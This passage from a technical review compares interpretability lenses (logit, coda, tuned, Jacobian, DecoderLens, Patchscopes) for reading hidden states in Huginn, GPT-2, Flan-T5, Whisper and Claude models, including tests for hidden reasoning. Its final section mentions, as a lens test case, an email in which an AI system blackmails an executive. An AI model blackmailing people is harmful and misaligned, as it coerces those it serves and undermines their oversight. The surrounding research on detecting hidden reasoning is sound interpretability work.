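This makes Huginn an unusually favourable case. If someone stops a 16-pass run after pass 8 and sends R4's output through the coda, skipping the 32 blocks in the last 8 passes, the result is exactly what Huginn would have predicted in an 8-pass run from the same starting noise.

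Huginn's benchmark scores after different numbers of passes therefore also measure how well the readout works. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions where guessing scores 25%, Geiping and colleagues report 34.9% after one pass, 49.1% after four, 65.1% after eight, 69.5% after 16 and 69.9% after 32. When they let the model stop once two successive passes gave nearly the same prediction (a KL divergence below 0.0005), its score on a conversation benchmark barely changed, from 5.63 to 5.56.

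The coda had less training on states from the first few passes than on later ones. The formula for the distribution, with a mean of 32, implies that only about one draw in a thousand was four or lower, and about 1.5% were eight or lower. One in a thousand still amounts to about 800 million of the 800 billion training tokens. But if a readout from pass 2 makes no sense, the state may be unfinished or the coda may have had too little training on such states, and we can't tell which from the readout alone.

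### Two lenses on the same states

In July 2025, Lu and colleagues used the coda to look for hidden reasoning in Huginn. Their coda lens is the extended logit lens with k = 2, plus the extra normalisation that Huginn's own code applies:

CodaLens(h_i) = Norm(C(Norm(h_i))) W_U

They compared it with the plain logit lens at the last position of the prompt. With 16 passes, Huginn unrolls into 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks, and they applied both lenses after each one.

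The questions were short arithmetic problems such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". A system message and four worked examples told the model to give only the final answer, which kept it from writing out its reasoning. Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. For the first 100, Lu and colleagues recorded the average rank of the token that Huginn eventually predicted. A good rank in this test therefore means agreement with the model's output, which was often wrong.

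With both lenses, the rank of the eventual token swung by large factors in a cycle of four blocks, but the two cycles were opposite. The logit lens ranked the token fairly high after R1, R2 and R3 and very low after R4, while the coda lens ranked it high after R4 and low after most of the other blocks.

The share of numbers among the top five tokens reversed in the same way. Lu and colleagues counted any token that could begin a whole number, including a minus sign. With the logit lens, a large share of the top tokens after R1, R2 and R3 qualified and almost none after R4. With the coda lens, nearly all qualified after R4 and virtually none after R1 or R2. Their top-five lists for one question, after the 16th pass, show the pattern clearly:

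| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| After R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| After R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

A researcher who had only the logit lens might conclude that R4 erases the numbers. The coda lens finds them in the same vector.

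A list of digits does not show that Huginn has computed anything, because four examples with numeric answers are enough to make a number likely, whatever the sum. Comparing questions is more informative. After the first pass, the coda lens on R4 gave "-", "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The", in that order, for all three questions that Lu and colleagues list, so this readout was a default output with no visible trace of the particular sum. After the eighth pass, all three lists consisted of digits, but their first digits differed (1, 6 and 5).

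### Why the lenses disagree

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output has two uses. It goes back to R1 for the next pass and, after the last pass, goes to the coda. Serving both uses may force R4 to represent information in its own way.

Training explains the coda's half of the pattern more directly. The coda was trained only on R4's output, and it does well on that input. A readout after R1 skips R2, R3 and R4. Three blocks would be a small gap in an 80-block model, but they are most of a pass in Huginn, where each of the four blocks probably does a larger and more specialised share of the computation.

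Ouro-2.6B, another looped model, supports this explanation. It runs all of its 48 blocks four times and has no coda. Its developers trained the unembedding on the state at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid applied the plain logit lens at the ends of the first three loops, and its predictions diverged from the final output by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats respectively (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By the end of the third loop, the top token matched the model's final choice 92% of the time. But one block before the end of the fourth loop, after more computation, the divergence rose to 0.8 nats and the agreement fell to 71%. Readability depended on whether training had used the state as an output, and being close to the end was not enough.

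The logit lens works on Huginn after R1, R2 and R3 but fails after R4, and this half of the pattern is harder to explain. Training never applied the unembedding directly to any recurrent block's output, so Huginn's training history doesn't explain the difference.

Lu and colleagues found the readout at its worst after the last recurrent block, but this may not always hold. Wang and Reid used the logit lens on Huginn with eight prompts and measured the probability it gave to the token the model produced next. From the third pass on, this probability was between 0.02 and 0.045, and within each pass it peaked after the last recurrent block. Wang and Reid averaged over every position in chat replies, while Lu and colleagues looked at one position in arithmetic questions, and common words may be easier to decode than digits. The two papers may also number the layers differently. Nobody seems to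 have run both measures on the same prompts.

The size of the swings is easier to explain. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) proved that if a loop settles, so that another pass returns the same state, then the state after each block in the loop settles too, though each block can have a different fixed point. When they ran Huginn for 128 passes on maths word problems, its states quickly approached such points for all but about 0.02% of tokens, whose states did something else, such as circling indefinitely. Once Huginn settles, its state still changes from block to block, repeating the same four vectors on every pass. A plot of all the blocks in order will therefore zigzag however many passes the model makes, although a plot of R4 alone can be smooth.

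Lu and colleagues took the zigzag as a sign that Huginn lacks the gradual refinement found in ordinary transformers. Blayney and colleagues point out that this earlier analysis did not separate the passes. When they separated them, the plain logit lens's accuracy tended to rise towards the end of the looped block, across the models they studied. Unlike the other looped models they studied, Huginn spread its attention over the text in a way that did not resemble any ordinary model they compared it with. They attribute this to the repeated normalisation of the residual stream.

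### Looking for intermediate results

A person who works out 2 × 3 + 1 gets 6 first and then 7. If Huginn did the same in its hidden states, the token "6" should rise in the ranking and "7" should follow some passes later. Lu and colleagues looked for this delay in 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They used the logit lens after R3 and the coda lens after R4, because those combinations had worked best, and tracked the unrelated token "the" for comparison.

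Lu and colleagues found no such delay. With both lenses, the two digits rose quickly together during the first few passes, and the final result mostly ranked above the intermediate one. They found no clear sign of a sequence in the other blocks either. For most questions, however, the two digits briefly swapped order around the sixth pass. They say this could mean the model re-evaluates its answer in light of the intermediate result, and leave the question for future work.

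The researchers found little evidence of step-by-step hidden reasoning, but they say their results do not rule it out, since such reasoning could be subtler or more spread out than these tools can detect. They recommend interventions such as swapping hidden states between runs.

The test could also mislead in either direction. "The" is a weak control, because the prompt makes every digit likely and "the" unlikely. Without a third digit that plays no part in the sum, it's unclear how much of the intermediate result's high rank comes from its being a digit. The coda is also a poor tool for finding intermediate results, because it was trained to predict the next token, which here is the answer. The coda lens shows what Huginn would output if it stopped at that point, so it could well miss a "6" that the recurrent blocks were about to use.

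Lu and colleagues also tested whether extra passes could replace written reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn scored 3.1% with four passes and 4.9% with 32 when it wrote no steps, and it did no better with any other number of passes up to 256. With written steps it scored 24.9%, or 38.1% under more lenient marking of the answer's format. So if Huginn does reason in its hidden states, the benefit on these problems is small.

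### Other readouts of Huginn

Von Busch (2026) came up with the coda lens independently during a 30-hour research sprint. As in the work of Lu and colleagues, the coda lens produced readable tokens where the plain lens had mostly failed. The write-up, BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, follows Huginn through the sum 732 + 359 for 32 passes. Up to pass 22, the top choice for the third token of the answer was "0". At pass 23 it changed to "9", and the model went on to give the correct answer, 1091. A run of only 16 passes would have printed the "0", so the change is not an artefact of the lens. In a true-or-false puzzle about whether a dog is herbivorous, most of the probability gradually settled on the correct answer, "False". These are single examples from a preliminary project, so they show that late corrections happen but not how often.

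In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) decoded Huginn's state after each pass while it solved GSM8K problems and tracked the gap between the two leading tokens. For most tokens the gap widened steadily, but for about 10 to 15% it widened early and then partly narrowed. Many of these were numbers, arithmetic operators and words like "So" that begin a new step. Replacing these tokens at random made 52.9% of previously correct solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% when steadier tokens were replaced. A confident early readout is therefore least reliable at the positions a researcher would most like to understand.

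Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, measured how quickly the readout approaches the final prediction. They sent R4's output through the coda after each pass of a 32-pass run. The divergence from the final prediction was 3.0 nats after the first pass and 0.04 after the 16th. The readout's answer differed from the final one on 51% of ARC-Challenge's multiple-choice questions after the first pass and on 7% after the 16th.

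They then put the early readouts to use. They took the difference between the final logits and the first-pass logits, added half of it to the final logits, and let the model answer with the result:

new logits = final + 0.5 × (final − first pass)

Huginn's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 3.07 points when Liu and colleagues used the first pass in the formula, but by only 0.17 when they used the 16th pass instead. They interpret the difference between readouts as the direction in which the loop was moving the prediction, which the formula extends a little further. The lists from Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation, which could also be true. If the first-pass readout is largely a default output that is the same for every question, subtracting it removes a constant bias, much as subtracting an average state's logits does in an ordinary model.

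The same study gives some evidence that the coda translates the hidden state rather than only adding computation. Huginn's loop starts from random noise, and traces of it remain in the early states. Combining an early hidden state with the final one before the coda lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while combining their logits after it raised accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coda filters out the leftover noise. By the sixth pass, combining the hidden states before the coda also raised accuracy, by 0.83 points.

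Even a faithful readout can mislead about what happens next, because Huginn evidently keeps recomputing its answer from the input. If the coda lens gives "Tokyo" after passes 5, 10 and 15, the three readouts are closer to three separate calculations than to one answer stored at pass 5. Wang and Reid tested whether Huginn stores its answer by changing the prelude's output e partway through a run, so that the loop began to receive a prompt that differed in one word while the state still contained whatever it had computed from the original prompt. In all 30 tests, the model ended up giving the new prompt's answer, even when the switch came at pass 12 of 16, and the old answer faded within about two passes.

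### Reading an encoder through its decoder

Models for translation and speech recognition often have a much larger output stage. An encoder turns the whole input into vectors, and a separate decoder generates the output one token at a time, attending to those vectors. No residual stream connects the two, so the plain logit lens cannot be used on the encoder.

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, found a simple way round this. They stop the encoder early and give the decoder the states from layer i instead of the last layer:

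DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc_i(w)))

Here w is the input, Enc_i(w) is the table of states after encoder layer i, and f is the normalisation that usually follows the last layer. Like the extended logit lens, the method skips layers and needs no training, but it differs in keeping an entire second network and producing whole sentences.

Flan-T5's decoder, like the last blocks of GPT-Neo, was not trained to read intermediate states, since it only received the output of the final encoder layer. Langedijk and colleagues nevertheless got sensible output from many middle layers. They asked three sizes of Flan-T5, a question-answering model with 24 encoder layers, for the capitals of all 193 UN member states. Some middle layer always beat the last one when the prompts had normal capitalisation, but the last layer was best when they were lowercase. Asked about Colombia, the middle-sized model gave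 a full and correct sentence from layer 12, a remark about friendly Colombians from layer 16, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19 and "bogota" from layer 24. Looking only at layer 19 would therefore give a very wrong idea of what the encoder had worked out.

Langedijk and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small models with six encoder layers, which they had trained to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Given the output of layer 3, the decoder could solve simple lists of conditions joined by "and", but it failed on formulas with an exclusive "or", where exactly one of two parts must be true. For "either not-d or not-a, but not both", it made both variables false, which satisfies each part separately but breaks the rule that connects them. The decoder produced this kind of solution for at least one half of a two-part formula in 87% of cases. The correct answer appeared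 at layer 4. This suggests that the encoder handles each variable separately before combining them, a more specific finding than any readout of Huginn has provided.

The logic models' decoder could also produce the answer format by itself. Even when the researchers fed it random noise, it wrote variables and values in the correct order. Nearly all wrong answers were still in the right format, with variables in order and a value for each. For a typical formula, about 29% of all well-formed answers are correct, and answers decoded from the first two layers were correct no more often than that.

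In a translation model the same tendency is harder to spot, because the output is fluent. Langedijk and colleagues gave NLLB-600M an English sentence about a man who appeared on a shopping channel. Using the encoder's layer 1 states, the decoder produced a grammatical French sentence about pausing a conversation on television. With layer 4, the output said that a television channel had been put up for sale, and with layer 5 it got the main facts right. For translation into Xhosa and Zulu, which have far less training data, quality did not jump halfway through the encoder as it did for other languages. The researchers suspect that the decoder couldn't use the unfamiliar states. If so, the poor output is weak evidence about what information those states contained.

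Whisper, a speech recogniser, failed in both ways on a recording about switching off gadgets to save energy. The first seven of its 24 encoder layers produced no text. Layers 8 to 14 produced phrases that were not in the recording, including "tornado" and a greeting to someone called Tony. Layer 15 produced almost the whole sentence, but with "not news" in place of "not in use", and layer 21 corrected the mistake.

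Langedijk and colleagues attribute the empty and invented outputs to drift between layers, and note that their method cannot show which part of a layer solves a task or how. They also suggest trying it on recurrent transformers, whose shared weights might make the intermediate states easier to interpret. Huginn's coda lens is close to that experiment, and its results depend heavily on where in the loop the state is taken from.

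## Replacing the skipped layers with something else

The extended logit lens skips all the blocks between the source layer and the last k blocks. Other methods fill that gap, for example with a trained map, the average effect of the skipped blocks, or the skipped blocks themselves running on a different text.

| Method | What comes between h_l and the final normalisation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
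| Logit lens | nothing | none |
| Extended logit lens | the last k blocks | none |
| Tuned lens | a trained matrix and a constant vector | training one map per layer |
| Jacobian lens | the average derivative of the remaining blocks | computing derivatives on 10 to 1,000 texts |
| Patchscopes | real blocks, usually running on another prompt | choosing the other prompt |

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_l and adds a vector b_l before decoding:

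TunedLens(h_l) = Norm(A_l h_l + b_l) W_U

The vector supplies the average of the missing updates, and the matrix corrects for drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues train each pair to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, averaged over a large sample of text. The target is the model's own prediction, not the actual next token, so training doesn't reward the map for encoding facts the model hasn't learned.

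Each map starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training the maps for all layers of a model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. For GPT-2 small, a map has about 591,000 parameters, whereas a separate unembedding for each layer would have 38.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training new unembeddings took longer and often gave worse perplexity. A lens can also be reused on a finetuned version of its model. On general text, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied to Vicuna 13B diverged from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

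In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It also gave a more sensible measure of an example's difficulty. Belrose and colleagues used each lens to count how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared that count with how late in training the model settled on the answer. The correlation was higher with the tuned lens on eight of eleven tasks. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, it was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

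The map also works together with a retained last block, in which case its output becomes that block's input:

g = A_l h_l + b_l

logits = Norm(g + F_L(g)) W_U

The map addresses both parts of the extended logit lens's error by filling in the predictable part of the skipped updates and giving the last block a vector closer to its normal input. The same construction would work for any k, but each k would need its own set of maps.

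A map trained to predict the output may do so without using much information from the hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, examines this in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix was practically the identity, and without the constant vector its readout was almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens scored better at those depths mainly by adding the same vector to every state. Low perplexity at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a lens has extracted anything from the hidden state.

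### Do the lens and the model use the same directions?

A readout could depend on features that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens. They erased a direction by setting the state's component along it to the average over the dataset, and measured its influence as the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after the erasure. An optimiser found the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions during ordinary runs and measured how much the model's own output changed.

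At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Every direction that noticeably affected the lens also noticeably affected the model, but even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The same direction could still push the lens towards "dog" and the model towards "cat", so a second test compared how their output distributions shifted when the ten most influential components of a hidden state were replaced with those from another, randomly chosen text. In Pythia 160M, the shifts agreed more at later layers. At every layer, they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

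These tests support the tuned lens on average, but they can't confirm a particular word it gives for a prompt. Belrose and colleagues also left out the last block for Pythia, so the results don't cover k = 1. Researchers could run the same tests on the extended logit lens, because the tests only require a readout that accepts an altered vector.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. A small change in a hidden state h_l causes a small change in the final state, and the Jacobian is the matrix that relates the two. Its entry (i, j) is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of change in coordinate j of h_l. For one block, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, from the residual connection, plus the derivative of the block's update.

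The lens averages this matrix over many texts, over source positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t), for t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h_l) = Norm(J_l h_l) W_U

Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens.

The researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. For each text, the calculation needs one backward pass per coordinate of the final state, which would be 768 passes for GPT-2 small. Each pass covers all layers at once. Afterwards, a readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens made from ten texts beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and using more texts improved it modestly.

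The derivatives come from ordinary runs, so every block receives its normal input, unlike in the extended logit lens. But the Jacobian lens keeps only the average linear effect of the later layers. Suppose the later blocks double direction A in every text, while they turn direction B into direction C in half of all texts and into the opposite of C in the other half. The average keeps the doubling of A, but B's effects cancel out, even though B has an effect in every text.

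A linear map can be accurate on a single prompt. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, changed how the gradient is computed so that the Jacobian for one input sequence almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction. This worked on several model families, at up to 70 billion parameters. But such a map has the same drawback as an exact replay, and averaging over texts is meant to avoid that drawback.

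### What the average favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the size of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of v's effect on the final states. The lag coherence ρ_lag is close to 1 if the effect is the same at all later positions and close to 0 if it keeps changing and cancels out. The context coherence ρ_context measures the same consistency across texts, and it is 0 for direction B in the example above.

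The lens should easily pick up a document's topic, which affects many later words in much the same way, but mostly miss whether the next word is a noun or a verb, which changes from token to token. Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors on held-out text in four open models. The directions that the lens responds to most had the highest values of all three, and the values fell steadily as the lens's response weakened. Directions from standard statistical methods showed much less order.

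The formula does not depend on how much of the hidden state a direction accounts for. In Sonnet 4.5, the combination of lens directions that best matched a hidden state explained at most 10% of its variance beyond what random directions explained. A clear list of words may therefore describe only a small part of the hidden state.

Yan, Ding and colleagues interpret the average derivative differently. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that it would equal the best least-squares linear map from hidden states to future final states if hidden states were Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states aren't Gaussian, because a few coordinates take extreme values. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this source of error. They estimate both it and the error from replacing nonlinear blocks with a linear map in Qwen3-8B, and find that both shrink as the source layer approaches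 the output. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives, and report that a lens built from only the top 10 to 20% of positions recovered intermediate concepts significantly better.

These errors may explain why the Jacobian lens is noisy and mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Alternatively, those layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words. Anthropic's researchers tested this part of the model without a lens by blending the embeddings of two country names in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state stayed a blend in about the same proportions as the input. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. The model does change at about the depth where readouts become legible, but this doesn't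 rule out content in earlier layers that no current lens can read.

### Finding the steps before the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on six sets of prompts. Answering each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is absent from the prompt and differs from the answer. A lens's score depends on the highest rank it gives that concept at any layer.

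The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for questions that chain two facts and for word associations, but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on rhymes and associations, where the next token is just a line break or a full stop.

One prompt required the model to identify a planet before giving its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed word fragments at earlier layers and "Mars" and "red" at later ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first.

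The order reversed when the researchers measured agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the model. Much of the evidence on the extended logit lens comes from perplexity, bias and agreement with the output, so it shows how well the method predicts the next token but not how well the method finds the concepts the model used along the way.

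### Could the last layers hide those steps?

Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the Jacobian lens gave "orange" as its top token across a range of layers, then switched in the last few layers to "edly", the rest of the word. The same switch appears in ordinary text, where the lens's accuracy at predicting the next token rises steeply over about the last 8% of the model.

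The extended logit lens runs those layers. In an ordinary run, they receive a state that already contains preparation for "edly". A middle-layer state would contain "orange" but much less of that preparation. The layers might pass "orange" on to the unembedding or suppress it. If they had access to the context, they might compute "edly" themselves.

The Jacobian lens, which did best at finding intermediate concepts, provides indirect evidence that the last block can add noise. This is the only block that the k = 1 version keeps. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers normally measured derivatives only up to the output of the second-to-last block, because including the last one sometimes added noisy words. They suspect that the last block mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and has less to do with meaning.

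The improvement from leaving out the last block was small, though, and an average derivative isn't the same as running the block on a real vector. In the smallest GPT-Neo, the last block also makes the state readable. The block may both convert the state and suppress some of its content, in proportions that vary between models.

This would be easy to test, because Anthropic published the prompts. A researcher could run the extended logit lens on an open model with k set to 0, 1, 2 and 4 and count how often the intermediate concept appears in the top ten. If "Mars" became rarer and "red" more common as k grew, the retained blocks would be hiding the intermediate step.

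### Changing what the lens shows

A correct readout doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. The Jacobian lens makes it easy to test whether it does, because the lens assigns each token a fixed direction at each layer. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction the hidden state contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap.

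When Claude read the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that chain two facts, similar swaps made the answer matching the new concept the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the logit lens's or tuned lens's directions worked substantially less often.

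The model apparently used "spider" before it had worked out "8". The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the first swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In another experiment, the same word was readable in several tasks but affected the output in only some of them. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to continue the text or to name an author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

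In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap, so some of these concepts may not line up with the direction for any single token.

The extended logit lens has no fixed direction for "spider", because the last blocks are nonlinear. A researcher could compute the gradient of the "spider" logit with respect to h_l, but that direction would be valid only near that state. It may be simpler to find a word with the extended logit lens and then test it by swapping Jacobian lens directions.

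### GPT-2 and other open models

The self-described beginner's forum post that measured the logit lens on GPT-2 small was mainly an attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens. It compared the median rank each lens gave to the model's own top token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where the median ranks were nearly equal (220 and 221).

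The first version of this lens used only 30 texts, while Anthropic used 1,000. The small sample is probably not the main reason it failed, since refitting on 150 texts changed little and ten texts had been enough for Sonnet 4.5. Excluding the first 32 positions of each text from the average helped much more, cutting the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, but the logit lens still did far better.

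The choice of measure explains part of the result. In Claude, the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate concepts. But the test also included tokens further ahead, which the Jacobian lens should predict well because it averages over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats on each of the five tokens tested. The choice of measure is a weaker explanation for this gap, and the method may work poorly on small models.

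The Jacobian lens is also affected by the constant bias towards common tokens that inflated the logit lens's ranks in this post. In GPT-2 small, the size of each token's bias correlated at 0.66 with the log of its frequency. Subtracting the bias moved the Jacobian lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 2,759 to 40,992, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. The logit lens stayed ahead of the Jacobian lens after this correction.

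The Jacobian lens seemed to win at seven of the 11 layers when all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were zero. But across 60 prompts, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all filler. Counting the distinct top tokens over a set of unrelated prompts is a quick check that would also work for the extended logit lens.

An engineer who fitted the lens to GPT-2 medium also found it worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l, which mixes in the logit lens, steadily improved its predictions. At layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, slightly above the logit lens's 0.275, but the test was small.

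Results on newer open models are more encouraging, though many are single examples. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tested the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobian lens, fitted on 616 texts, showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, gives a similar example from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. For a French sentence asking which season comes after summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top around layers 16 and 17. The logit lens ranked them 999th or lower at those layers. Outside researchers also replicated several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens fitted on only 25 texts.

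The advantage does not hold for every large model, since Brauer and colleagues found a near-tie in DeepSeek V3. That result fits Anthropic's finding that the two lenses agree closely in the last layers, so the extra matrix is most likely to help with earlier source layers.

### Moving the state into another prompt

Patchscopes, a framework from 2024, uses the model's real blocks but can change the text around the hidden state. The researcher takes h_l from position t of a source prompt and runs the model on a target prompt up to layer m. The vector then replaces the target's own hidden state at some position s, and the remaining blocks run as usual:

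logits = Norm(B_L(… B_(m+1)(target states at layer m, with h_l at position s) …)) W_U

The framework also allows a transformation of h_l before insertion, or a different model for the target prompt. Without either, several methods turn out to be special cases:

- With the same prompt, the same position and m = l, nothing changes and the result is an exact replay.
- With the same prompt and position but m = L − k, it is the extended logit lens in the version that overwrites only position t.
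- With m = L, no blocks run after the insertion and the result is the logit lens.
- With a target of one position and m = L − k, it is the extended logit lens on a lone vector.

The version that moves all positions up together needs a replacement at every position instead of one.

A separate target prompt stops attention in the later layers from fetching words from the original text. If the target never mentions Mary, her name has to come from the inserted vector or from what the blocks compute from it. A common target is a list of words that each appear twice, such as "cat cat; hello hello;", followed by a placeholder that the vector replaces. The pattern makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the vector represents.

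The researcher can also insert the state at the layer it came from. This removes the mismatch that affects the extended logit lens, because no block receives a vector from the wrong depth, but the state still arrives in an unfamiliar context. All the remaining blocks also run, and they may compute the answer themselves. Choosing a later target layer reduces the number of blocks that run but brings back the mismatch. The two-token readout of Ma and colleagues keeps each state at the layer it came from.

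Preparing a target prompt requires no training, but each readout requires running part of the model, whereas the Jacobian lens needs only a matrix multiplication. The answer can also depend on the wording of the target prompt, so a control vector is as important here as for the extended logit lens.

Later methods train a second model to describe hidden states in full sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that such methods need far more compute than a lens and are more likely to produce content that the hidden state doesn't contain. It also presents a compromise, the oracle lens, in which one model generates short phrases and a second, fixed model converts each phrase into a vector. The first model is trained to generate phrases whose vectors can be combined to approximate the original hidden state.

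When applied to an email in which an AI system blackmails an executive, the Jacobian lens could show only the fragment "black", because "blackmail" takes more than one token. The oracle lens produced the phrase "blackmail him by revealing". On average, however, its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after rescaling to even out the coordinates. The extended logit lens, like the Jacobian lens, can show only single tokens, no matter how many blocks it runs.
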